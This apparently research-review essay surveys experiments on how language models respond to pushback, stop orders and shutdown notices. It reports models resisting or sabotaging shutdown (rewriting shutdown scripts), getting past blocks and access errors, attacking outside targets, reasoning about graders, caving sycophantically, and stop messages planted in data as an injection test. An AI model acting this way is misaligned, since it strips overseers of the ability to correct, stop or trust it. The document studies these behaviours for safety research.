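Most of the agreement was in place before the models were trained on ratings. That training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The ratings did favour agreement, since the chosen replies activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many example dialogues as rated pairs. Many of those examples were written by other models that had themselves been trained on ratings, so human ratings may also have had an indirect effect.

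In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose most (11.7 points) in the last stage of training, which rewarded tasks with checkable answers. Task rewards therefore don't necessarily make a model less likely to agree.

The first three rows of the table are some evidence against the argument from conversation. If pretrained models had learned from people to resist correction, they should abandon right answers less often than post-trained assistants, but they abandoned them more often in every model family. The comparison is rough because pretrained models also produced many malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out. None of the tests involved an order, and a model that shares all of a user's opinions could still argue when told to stop.

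### "Are you sure?"

Experiments on correction address the question more directly. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, and challenged each answer in one of five ways. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. They changed 27.3% of answers when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and 57.3% when "I don't think so" came before it. The smallest Llama 2 model apologised in 93% of its conversations.

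Telling someone they are wrong resembles accusing them, and people usually deny accusations promptly. A model that apologises nine times in ten when told it is wrong has either lost this tendency or never had it.

Laban and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows that such limits can change the result. Lee challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. These are the figures for one of them, Qwen3-4B, on general exam questions:

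| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge raises accuracy when the model's starting accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k). With the longer replies this threshold is 76%, and Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so a challenge helped. With the same c and k, a challenge would lower its accuracy on questions it got right 90% of the time.

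Lee also recorded whether a reply began by conceding, as in "You're right". OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its longer replies this way but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. This resembles the agent that says "All right" and carries on working, though here the mismatch is harmless. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the reverse in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Under repeated pushback, the most common failure among the strong reasoners was that the working stayed correct while the stated answer changed to a wrong one. Neither an opening concession nor correct working, then, reliably shows which answer a model will give.

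Lee's challenge gave no hint of the right answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the act of challenging from the content of the challenge. Some follow-up messages only asked again, agreed or said the answer was wrong. Others also supplied a right or wrong answer. Tran took 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked twice. Asking three more times corrected two of the answers and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When a message supplied a plausible wrong answer, models abandoned many of their right answers.

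Tran found that models correct almost none of their errors after an empty challenge, while Lee found that they can correct 43%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Tran asked for brief answers to factual questions, and a model that doesn't know a fact can't work it out by thinking for longer. Lee's models chose from four options and had room to reason.

The newest models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations, mostly about short moral dilemmas, about 760,000 times with eleven frontier models. They matched each replay with a version without the user's pushback, to subtract changes in answer that would have happened anyway. A user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge with no opinion moved it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved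 more under the challenge (21.7 points) than under the opinion (13.1), and Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under either. Across ten of the models, the effect of an opinion was almost unrelated to the effect of a challenge.

This suggests that models have no single level of agreeableness that would predict how they respond to an order to stop. It also fits the idea that models respond differently to different conversational acts, although the two kinds of pushback differed in content as well as form.

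By some measures, sycophancy is now low. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer when challenged. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own audit, which scores excessive praise, agreement and contrition from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77.

### Yielding without improving

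The same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude. They then gave the models advice attributed to another, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. They showed the model its first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

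Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer made it much less likely to change that answer. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, it changed in 39.2% and 85.0% of trials, respectively. Simple copying does not explain this, because in an easier task the model changed wrong first answers that the researchers had planted far more often than its own correct ones.

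Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. Applied to this example, that would cut its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. It gave supporting advice close to the right weight.

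An agent can usually see its earlier work, so both effects could apply to it. It might keep its plan until someone objects and then abandon it too quickly. The tendency to keep a visible answer could also look like resistance to correction, but in this experiment it appeared even when nobody had disagreed, so a habit of arguing with objections does not explain it.

Accepting a correction also doesn't ensure that the next attempt is better. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong attempt, another model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below what they could have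 reached by using all the feedback.

The researchers then examined why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some problems. Failure to take in clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of these problems, depending on the version and the subject. Neither the models' confidence in their first answers nor their familiarity with the topic explained this failure. The models did better when they chose from answers they had not yet tried, which suggests that repeating earlier answers is part of the problem.

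Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but the models did not refuse to try again. Accepting a correction requires both willingness to change and the ability to find a better answer, and post-training on agreeable dialogues mainly teaches willingness. An agent can reply "You're right, I'll fix the dates" and then produce the same wrong dates. A study that measured only whether the dates improved would count this as resistance, even though the agent never objected.

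### Obedience under pressure

Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s tested whether people would obey an experimenter who told them to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. In his best-known result, 65% of participants continued to the highest level. In a 2026 version, eleven open-weight models played the person giving the shocks, with twelve buttons and scripted replies from everyone else. When a model refused, up to five scripted messages urged it to continue. In half the conditions, the last of these messages threatened to shut the model down unless it complied.

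Ten of the eleven models pressed the highest button in at least one trial, and some did so nearly every time. The average rate was lower than Milgram's. Models pressed the highest button in about 25% of trials when they could see their own earlier comments, and in about 36% when the software had removed those comments.

Some of this obedience came from the software, which discarded any reply in the wrong format and prompted the model again. Some models tended to break the format when they refused, so the software could discard a refusal and record a later "pressed" instead.

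The shutdown threat made less difference than either of the other conditions the researchers varied. This evidence is weak because they ran no significance tests and the threat appeared only after a model had refused several times. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, refused sooner in the conditions that included the threat.

A separate set of tests used threats from the start. Eight models received questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. The correct response was to decline, but the instructions put increasing pressure on the models to answer.

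| Instruction | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 87.6% |
| Try to answer even if unsure | 90.7% |
| Answer directly and do not say "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| Always answer and never refuse | 53.7% |
| Comply, or face shutdown and replacement | 51.5% |

Models correctly declined to answer far less often when the instructions forbade them to admit ignorance. Adding a threat of replacement to that instruction made little difference. The models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never invented an answer under the "never refuse" instruction, while Qwen 2.5-72B correctly declined only 14.3% of the time.

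In a smaller follow-up with medical, legal and technical questions, the threat had a larger effect, cutting correct refusals from 70.5% to 44.8%. The size of that drop is uncertain because two methods of scoring the replies agreed barely more often than chance, but the change was towards compliance.

An earlier experiment with eleven models separated the effect of a threat to the model's survival from that of the instruction to answer. The threat had almost no effect without the instruction. The instruction lowered accuracy in eight models even when it came with a harmless message about a quality audit. Replacing that message with the threat had mixed effects. DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss grew from 9.3 points to 30.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's shrank from 26.9 to 16.2. Gemini's result could mean that the threat provoked some resistance, but nobody has tested that explanation.

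If models had learned from people to object to threats, a threat should have produced more refusals, particularly in these tests, where refusing was also the correct answer. In most of these results, it produced about as many or fewer, which is evidence against a strong conversational habit surviving post-training. The results are weaker evidence about self-preservation, because obeying a threat could also help a model stay in operation. If the order were to stop, self-preservation would instead favor disobeying. An order to stop also requires the model to do less, whereas all these tests required it to do more.

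### Why a chat model cannot fall silent

A chat model can't comply in silence, as people often do. Each time the user sends a message, the software samples a reply from the model. The closest thing to silence is a reply whose first token is the marker that ends the turn, so

P(silence | c) = P(end marker comes first | c)

In ordinary example dialogues, the assistant answers every message with at least a few words. Training on these dialogues pushes the probability of an empty reply close to zero, whatever the user has just said.

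A video of a conversation with GPT-5.2 shows the result. The user asked to have the last word, and the model agreed and promised he would get it. It then replied to his goodbye with its own, and when he protested, it told him that the last word was now all his. After he made the stakes absurdly high, it promised to stay completely silent, but it still replied when he said he was leaving, to tell him it was staying quiet.

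A person who behaved like this would seem to be teasing or defying the user. But the model's replies were all agreeable, and the software prompted it for another after each new message. Training could make an empty reply more likely after a request for silence, or the software could stop prompting for replies once the user has ended the conversation. Until then, a comparison of models with people should count "Stopped." as silent compliance. Otherwise, it will find that models reply to every order, when they do so because the software prompts them to.

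This matters less for agents, because operators can judge them by whether the work stops.

### Training models to accept shutdown

The training described so far affects acceptance as a side effect, but some researchers aim at it directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on proposals by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents moved around a small grid, where they could press a button that delayed the end of the game. An ordinary agent that earns more by playing longer learns to press the button every time.

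Cullen and colleagues changed the reward so that it shrinks when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length and playing well at every length. They scored agents on neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and on usefulness, which is how well the agent pursues its goal within each length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

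Neutrality is meant to remove the motive for resisting shutdown, but a neutral agent would not always obey. If it could choose between two run lengths and delaying had no downside, it would still delay the end about half the time. Neutrality also might not affect a habit copied from conversation. A language model could be indifferent to how long it runs and still answer "Stop" with "Why?", because that is how people reply. The experiment could not test for this because the grid agents had learned nothing from human text.

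In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility a model's only goal. The model would follow other instructions because doing so keeps the people in charge able to guide and correct it. They suggest training on example dialogues, ratings and formal rewards for corrigible behaviour, then testing models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The paper is a research plan and reports no results.

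If told to maximise a company's profits, their ideal model would first ask about the timescale and the acceptable methods, but it would shut down without protest if told to. Training examples would have to teach this difference, because a model that learned only to ask questions before acting might also ask them before shutting down.

Potham and Harms also expect the word "corrigibility" to lead models towards ethical debate and balancing the interests of different groups, because of associations from pretraining. Their sample training text therefore replaces it with an invented word, "anapartistic". They give no measurements showing that the new word works better.

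## What models take a shutdown message to mean

Conversation could also lead a model to resist shutdown for a reason unrelated to preferred and dispreferred responses. Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and so look for the relevance of each remark. In one of his examples, someone beside a stationary car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver infers that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, because the remark would otherwise be useless.

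An agent working through maths problems might receive a message that its machine is about to shut down. The sender may want the agent to stop, or may be warning it about an obstacle to deal with. If the sender wants it to stop, but the agent takes the message as a warning and works round the shutdown, it has misread the sender's wishes without intending to defy them.

Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an inference like the driver's by adding a few words, such as "but it's closed today". If resistance to shutdown comes from such an inference, plainly telling the agent to let the shutdown happen should remove most of the resistance.

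### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model requested simple maths problems from a short list, one at a time, by running a command. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut the machine down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. The researchers counted only successful interference as non-compliance, so a model that hesitated and then let the machine shut down counted as compliant.

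*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the message said that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. A human reader would hardly have needed that last statement, so if Grok 4 was responding to ambiguity, it was treating instructions that most people would find clear as ambiguous.

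Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text in which a developer gives a model its standing instructions before any user writes to it. OpenAI trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users', and in Palisade's first experiments, in 2025, some models explained that they had ignored the user's instruction in order to follow the developer's. If that were the reason, moving the instruction to the system prompt should have increased obedience rather than reduced it. A model's own explanation of why it resisted is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

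In those first experiments, changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. The first wording may remind models of stories about AI, which are a separate explanation for resistance. Telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again substantially increased resistance in every model tested.

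The obvious interpretation of that increase is that the models had some preference for survival. Another, based on relevance, is that they took the extra sentence as a sign that the sender wanted the copy kept, since people rarely mention that something is the only copy unless they think its loss matters. The Palisade researchers also thought the models had probably recognised such an unlikely situation as fiction.

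It is hard to explain why models differ in how often they interfere with shutdown by looking at the text they learned from. In an early set of 100 trials without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 interfered 79 times. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did, with or without the instruction. All of these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so a habit common in that writing can't be enough to produce the behaviour. Later training by their developers must have either created it in o3 or suppressed it in the others.

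### Google DeepMind's version

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar test it built for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran 1,000 episodes in each condition and counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
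| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is less worrying than it looks. The notice is phrased as a warning that the machine will shut down if you ask for the next problem. Someone who hears "If you open that door, the alarm will go off" will leave the door shut or turn the alarm off first. To count as compliant, Gemini had to ask for the next problem and let the machine shut down.

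The strict definition also groups very different actions together. The non-compliant episodes include attempts to interfere, but also attempts to submit answers early, save results or look at the files. James at the barbecue would also count as refusing under this definition, because he finished the last piece of carrot before getting up to help.

In some episodes Gemini issued no command because it reasoned that doing nothing was the way to accept the shutdown. That is close to the silent stop parents expect after an order, but it counted as non-compliance under the rule. The researchers therefore told the model in the third version of the instructions to keep requesting problems. They changed two things at once, so the rise from 84% to 100% may come partly from explaining the procedure and partly from stating the priority.

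Gemini's written reasoning gives some direct evidence about how it interpreted the notice. The team had a second copy of Gemini read the reasoning in the non-compliant episodes, and people checked a sample of its classifications. Without an advance instruction, 33% of these episodes raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. With one, the figure was 89%. The percentage rose while the number of episodes fell, as a conversion to counts per 1,000 episodes shows:

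| | No advance instruction | Advance instruction to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant episodes | 930 | 160 |
| Reasoning suspects the notice is part of the challenge | about 307 | about 142 |
| No such suspicion | about 623 | about 18 |

The advance instruction eliminated about 97% of the non-compliant episodes without this suspicion, but only about half of those with it. One explanation is that the instruction covers what to do about a genuine shutdown, but not how to judge whether this one is genuine. The team does not report how often suspicion appeared in compliant episodes, so we can't tell whether it made resistance more likely.

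OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each when given the clarified instructions. Zero cases in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with up to about 0.6%. A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot repeated part of this comparison on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and its looser definition of non-compliance. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none.

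### Unclear instructions, instrumental reasoning or a grader

The DeepMind team attributes the resistance to unclear instructions. The user asked Gemini to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and the model could not tell which mattered more. When the team removed the conflict by placing the shutdown after the task, the resistance disappeared.

A commenter on the study objected that the instructions were not very ambiguous. If you were taking a maths quiz and the person in charge had told you to let go of your pen if someone came to take it, you would not hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison. If players found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, many would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. This comparison fits Gemini's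 reasoning, but it also means that a model can treat an operator's clear order as part of a game.

Another commenter preferred Omohundro's explanation, instrumental reasoning: the model tries to stay on for the sake of its task unless an explicit instruction matters more to it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley that makes this kind of reasoning precise. Suppose someone will press a shutdown button with probability g if the agent does nothing, and with a lower probability f if it interferes. Let U be the value the agent places on what happens if nobody presses the button, and P the value it places on what happens if someone does. In the simplest case, where the agent maximises expected value, interfering gains it

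(g − f)(U − P)

The gain from interfering, (g − f)(U − P), is positive whenever the agent would achieve more by staying on. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about these outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An instruction to allow shutdown can make the agent care about tampering too. If tampering lowers the agent's utility by k, the agent interferes only when the gain is greater than k. With g = 1, f = 0.1 and U − P = 10, the gain is 9, so the agent would resist if k were 5 and comply if k were 20.

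In these terms, the commenter believes DeepMind's clearer instructions increased k but left the incentive in place. The DeepMind team believes the incentive came from the user's request to finish the problems, and that the user can therefore withdraw it. Both views predict full compliance with the clearer instructions, so the 100% figures can't settle the dispute.

They disagree more about what will happen next. The commenter expects training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. For example, a model told to allow shutdown might still report its user to the authorities. It could work out afresh in each session that staying on was useful, without having a lasting wish to survive. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if developers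 can state a model's limits in plain language and have them override its goals. Neither expected a general instruction to obey the user's intent to be enough in this test. The team member's reason was that the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that neither the theory nor the experiments show that dangerous systems would resist shutdown. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so survival may serve one goal without serving them all together. The experiments used one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. These points limit the conclusions about catastrophe, but they don't explain why Grok 4 behaved as it did.

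A third explanation is that reasoning models have learned to satisfy a grader. After long training on tasks with checkable answers, they may behave as though a hidden grader would score every session. One reader who reran Palisade's code rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule. The model earned points for the maths until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only if the shutdown happened. With this rule, adding the sentence about never running again did not noticeably increase resistance. That fits score-seeking within the current session better than self-preservation. But the scoring rule also made the priority of shutdown clear, so the result fits equally well with the idea that models resist when their instructions are unclear.

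The explanations differ more in what they predict for experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Change | Unclear instructions | Instrumental reasoning | Satisfying a grader | Conversational habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give shutdown clear priority | Resistance disappears | Resistance falls if obeying outweighs the goal | Resistance falls if the model expects obedience to score well | Objections may continue even if the work stops |
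| Shut down after the task is finished | No resistance | None, unless the model has other goals | No resistance | Objections may continue |
| Replace the user's task with a goal learned in training | Clear instructions still work | Resistance is harder to remove | Depends on what training rewarded | No particular change |
| Keep the facts the same but turn the order into a request or a threat | Little change if all versions are equally clear | No change | No change | More objections to the threat |

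A commenter proposed the experiment in the third row, and the DeepMind team agreed that resistance would probably be stronger there. Nobody in the exchange proposed the experiment in the fourth row, the only one for which an explanation based on conversational habit would yield a distinct prediction.

Conversational habit adds little to the explanation of the results so far. The experiments scored actions and ignored what the models wrote, so a model could have complained and still counted as compliant. The shutdown notice also came from a program, and people's replies to one another are a poor guide to how anyone treats program output. The unfinished task is a simpler explanation than habit even for milder non-compliance, such as saving the results first, which resembles a person asking for a moment to finish. The same models did nothing of the kind when the shutdown came after the task.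 Researchers can test the role of habit more fairly by inserting a person's stop requests into recorded agent work.

Relevance explains more, though its explanation overlaps heavily with DeepMind's. A bare notice leaves models to work out why anyone mentioned the shutdown, which may be why the instructions were unclear to them. Relevance also predicts that a notice with a stated purpose ("We need this machine for another job, so please stop") would meet less resistance than a bare one, even if neither mentioned priority. DeepMind's warning about replacement gave a sort of reason, but compliance was already at 100%, so the reason could not have raised it.

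### Results from newer models

Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in September 2025 to cover the possibility that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

A much newer model also responded differently to a bare shutdown notice and an explicit instruction. Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory despite instructions not to interfere with that program, which shows that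 a direct prohibition doesn't always work. Nothing was threatening to shut the model down in that task, so a drive to finish the job explains its action better than self-preservation does.

A larger DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, showed similar resistance. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, adds that the model showed signs of recognising a test in 80% of the runs without extra guardrails, so Concordia AI advises interpreting the results with caution.

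Faisal also says the script would switch the model off once a task was done. If so, the result is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's finding that models never resisted a shutdown after they had finished. But V4 Pro reportedly kept working after it had disabled the script, so it may have had more to do.

The closest recent results from the leading American developers concern barriers other than shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two kinds of obstacle in office work. In one test, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe and sent a message telling the agent not to try anything similar. The agent fails if it retries the action or evades the block. In the other, the agent meets a restriction such as an "access denied" error, and fails if it looks for another way round it.

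| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past an explicit refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get past a warning or error | 64% | 19% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed about thirteen times as often when the obstacle was a warning or an error. Relevance would predict this, since an error message states a fact and the agent must decide whether the obstacle is a prohibition or a nuisance. The tasks in the two tests also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Astra's lower rates show that training can change how a model responds to such messages.

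The UK AI Security Institute ran a closer comparison on Astra, reported in the same OpenAI document. Astra faced difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. As in the shutdown tests, clearer wording removed nearly all of the behaviour.

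There is some evidence that Astra reasons about graders too. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Astra did a good deal of this in a test with extremely hard hacking problems, mostly considering whether the task was intentionally impossible. That is a question about why someone set the problem, much like Gemini's question about the shutdown notice. OpenAI also saw metagaming increase slightly during training, which fits the idea that training on graded tasks encourages it.

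In the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognised them as simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real targets. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

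## Objecting, delaying and carrying on in silence

People who decline a request usually give a reason or suggest an alternative. If models learned this from human text, we would expect an agent that resists a stop order to object ("This will leave the files half converted") or propose an alternative ("Could I finish this batch?"). An agent that resists only because its task is unfinished has no need to reply, since it can just run the next command. Whether an agent objects or carries on in silence is therefore some evidence of whether its resistance comes from human conversation or from the unfinished task.

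The evidence is imperfect because people also ignore requests. In the video recordings of small requests, they did so slightly more often than they refused. But writers have little reason to record a request that got no answer, so a model's training text probably contains more spoken refusals than ignored requests. An agent trained to finish tasks might also ask for more time simply because asking sometimes works.

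### Stop messages in recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. They cut each recording at a random point, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and had a model write the next reply as if it had done the earlier work itself.

The recordings came from three settings: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks on a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. Seven models, 50 tasks or sessions per setting, six stop messages and ten cutting points gave a planned total of 63,000 tests.

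An agent can't always tell who wrote a stop message, because an attacker could have hidden it in a file. The researchers therefore signed each message cryptographically and let the model check the signature. The model could also choose to stop, postpone or refuse. Replies that postponed, refused or issued more task commands counted as non-compliant, and empty or garbled replies counted as undecided. The software blocked all task commands, so the tests measured what models tried to do.

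Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. Another 2.4%, 6.0% and 1.9% of replies were undecided. The last two columns below come from a smaller experiment in which models could not check the signature.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer conversations | SWE-bench, no signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
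| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

When a signature was available, models chose to stop in 90% to 97% of tests, depending on the setting. Friends and relatives in the video recordings complied with 79% of small requests, such as passing a knife. Stopping work is a very different request, but compared with that baseline, these models are biased towards acceptance.

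The models also differ more than would be expected if their behavior were a habit learned from similar text. Biyani and colleagues separately tested nineteen models with only the plainest message, without a signature. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of tests and its Opus 5 in none. Fifteen of the nineteen models failed in at most 10% of tests.

### How the agents resisted

Non-compliant replies took very different forms in the three settings. These percentages combine the researchers' separate figures for replies with and without a successful signature check:

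| Form of non-compliance | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed | 16% | 19% | 54% |
| Refused | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Carried on without choosing either | 83% | 71% | 29% |

In the developer conversations, 70.5% of non-compliant replies explicitly postponed or refused, compared with 17% on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. The stop message arrived as the user's next message in the developer conversations, but as part of a command's output in the other two settings. The difference in rates seems at first to support the argument from conversation, since a habit learned from conversation should appear more often when someone talks to the agent.

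Models explicitly postponed or refused in about 1% of all tests, both in the developer conversations and on Terminal-Bench. These objections were a larger share of the failures in the conversations than on Terminal-Bench because fewer agents in the conversations carried on in silence. On SWE-bench, models explicitly objected in only about 0.1% of tests.

The scoring also favoured explicit decisions in the conversations. If an agent tried to continue working and also chose to postpone, the software recorded the postponement. One model, Qwen, produced nearly two-thirds of the failures in the conversations. The instructions had listed postponing and refusing as options, so an agent that chose one was not making a spontaneous counter-proposal.

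An agent that makes no formal choice may still explain itself in the text around its commands. A separate AI model gave each non-compliant reply one label for its stated reason:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
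| Accepts the request but chooses to postpone | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No justification | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

About half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no justification, which is unlike the way people refuse. On Terminal-Bench, most agents that resisted gave a reason, even though most made no formal choice to postpone or refuse. There were too few postponements and refusals to account for all the reasons, so at least 39% of the non-compliant replies there must have combined a recognisable reason with continued work.

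These reasons resemble those people give when they refuse, but most of them also fit the rival explanations. A drive to finish could lead an agent to write that "the task comes first", and uncertainty about who sent the message could lead it to express suspicion. Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels describe what agents wrote, which may not be why they carried on.

Models did not always comply even after the sender was confirmed. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed the signature, and in about four-fifths of those the model postponed complying. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown message and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted", a reason a person might well give.

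### When nobody can check the sender

Without a signature, non-compliance across the seven models averaged 6.6% on SWE-bench and 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. Most models' rates rose, but Grok's stayed at zero on SWE-bench and DeepSeek's fell slightly on Terminal-Bench.

Part of the increase comes from a scoring change that counted undecided replies as non-compliant. If we count every reply without a decision to stop as a failure in both versions, the failure rate still roughly doubles, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench.

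Of the 502 non-compliant replies without a signature, 385 (77%) did not stop, postpone or refuse. Biyani and colleagues describe these agents as simply continuing the task. This is evidence against a conversational habit, which should produce objections. The agents may have had a drive to finish, but they may also have dismissed an unexplained line of text as irrelevant. The scoring rule would also have counted an agent that fell silent as non-compliant, although silent compliance is the preferred response when one person gives another an order.

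Ignoring a stop message is sometimes correct. The researchers hid a stop message in each of 32 files and query results that each model read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Stopping was an error because the message was part of the data. Gemini stopped 26 times, Grok 15, GPT-5.6 Sol 12, Kimi and DeepSeek 5 each, Fable once and Qwen never.

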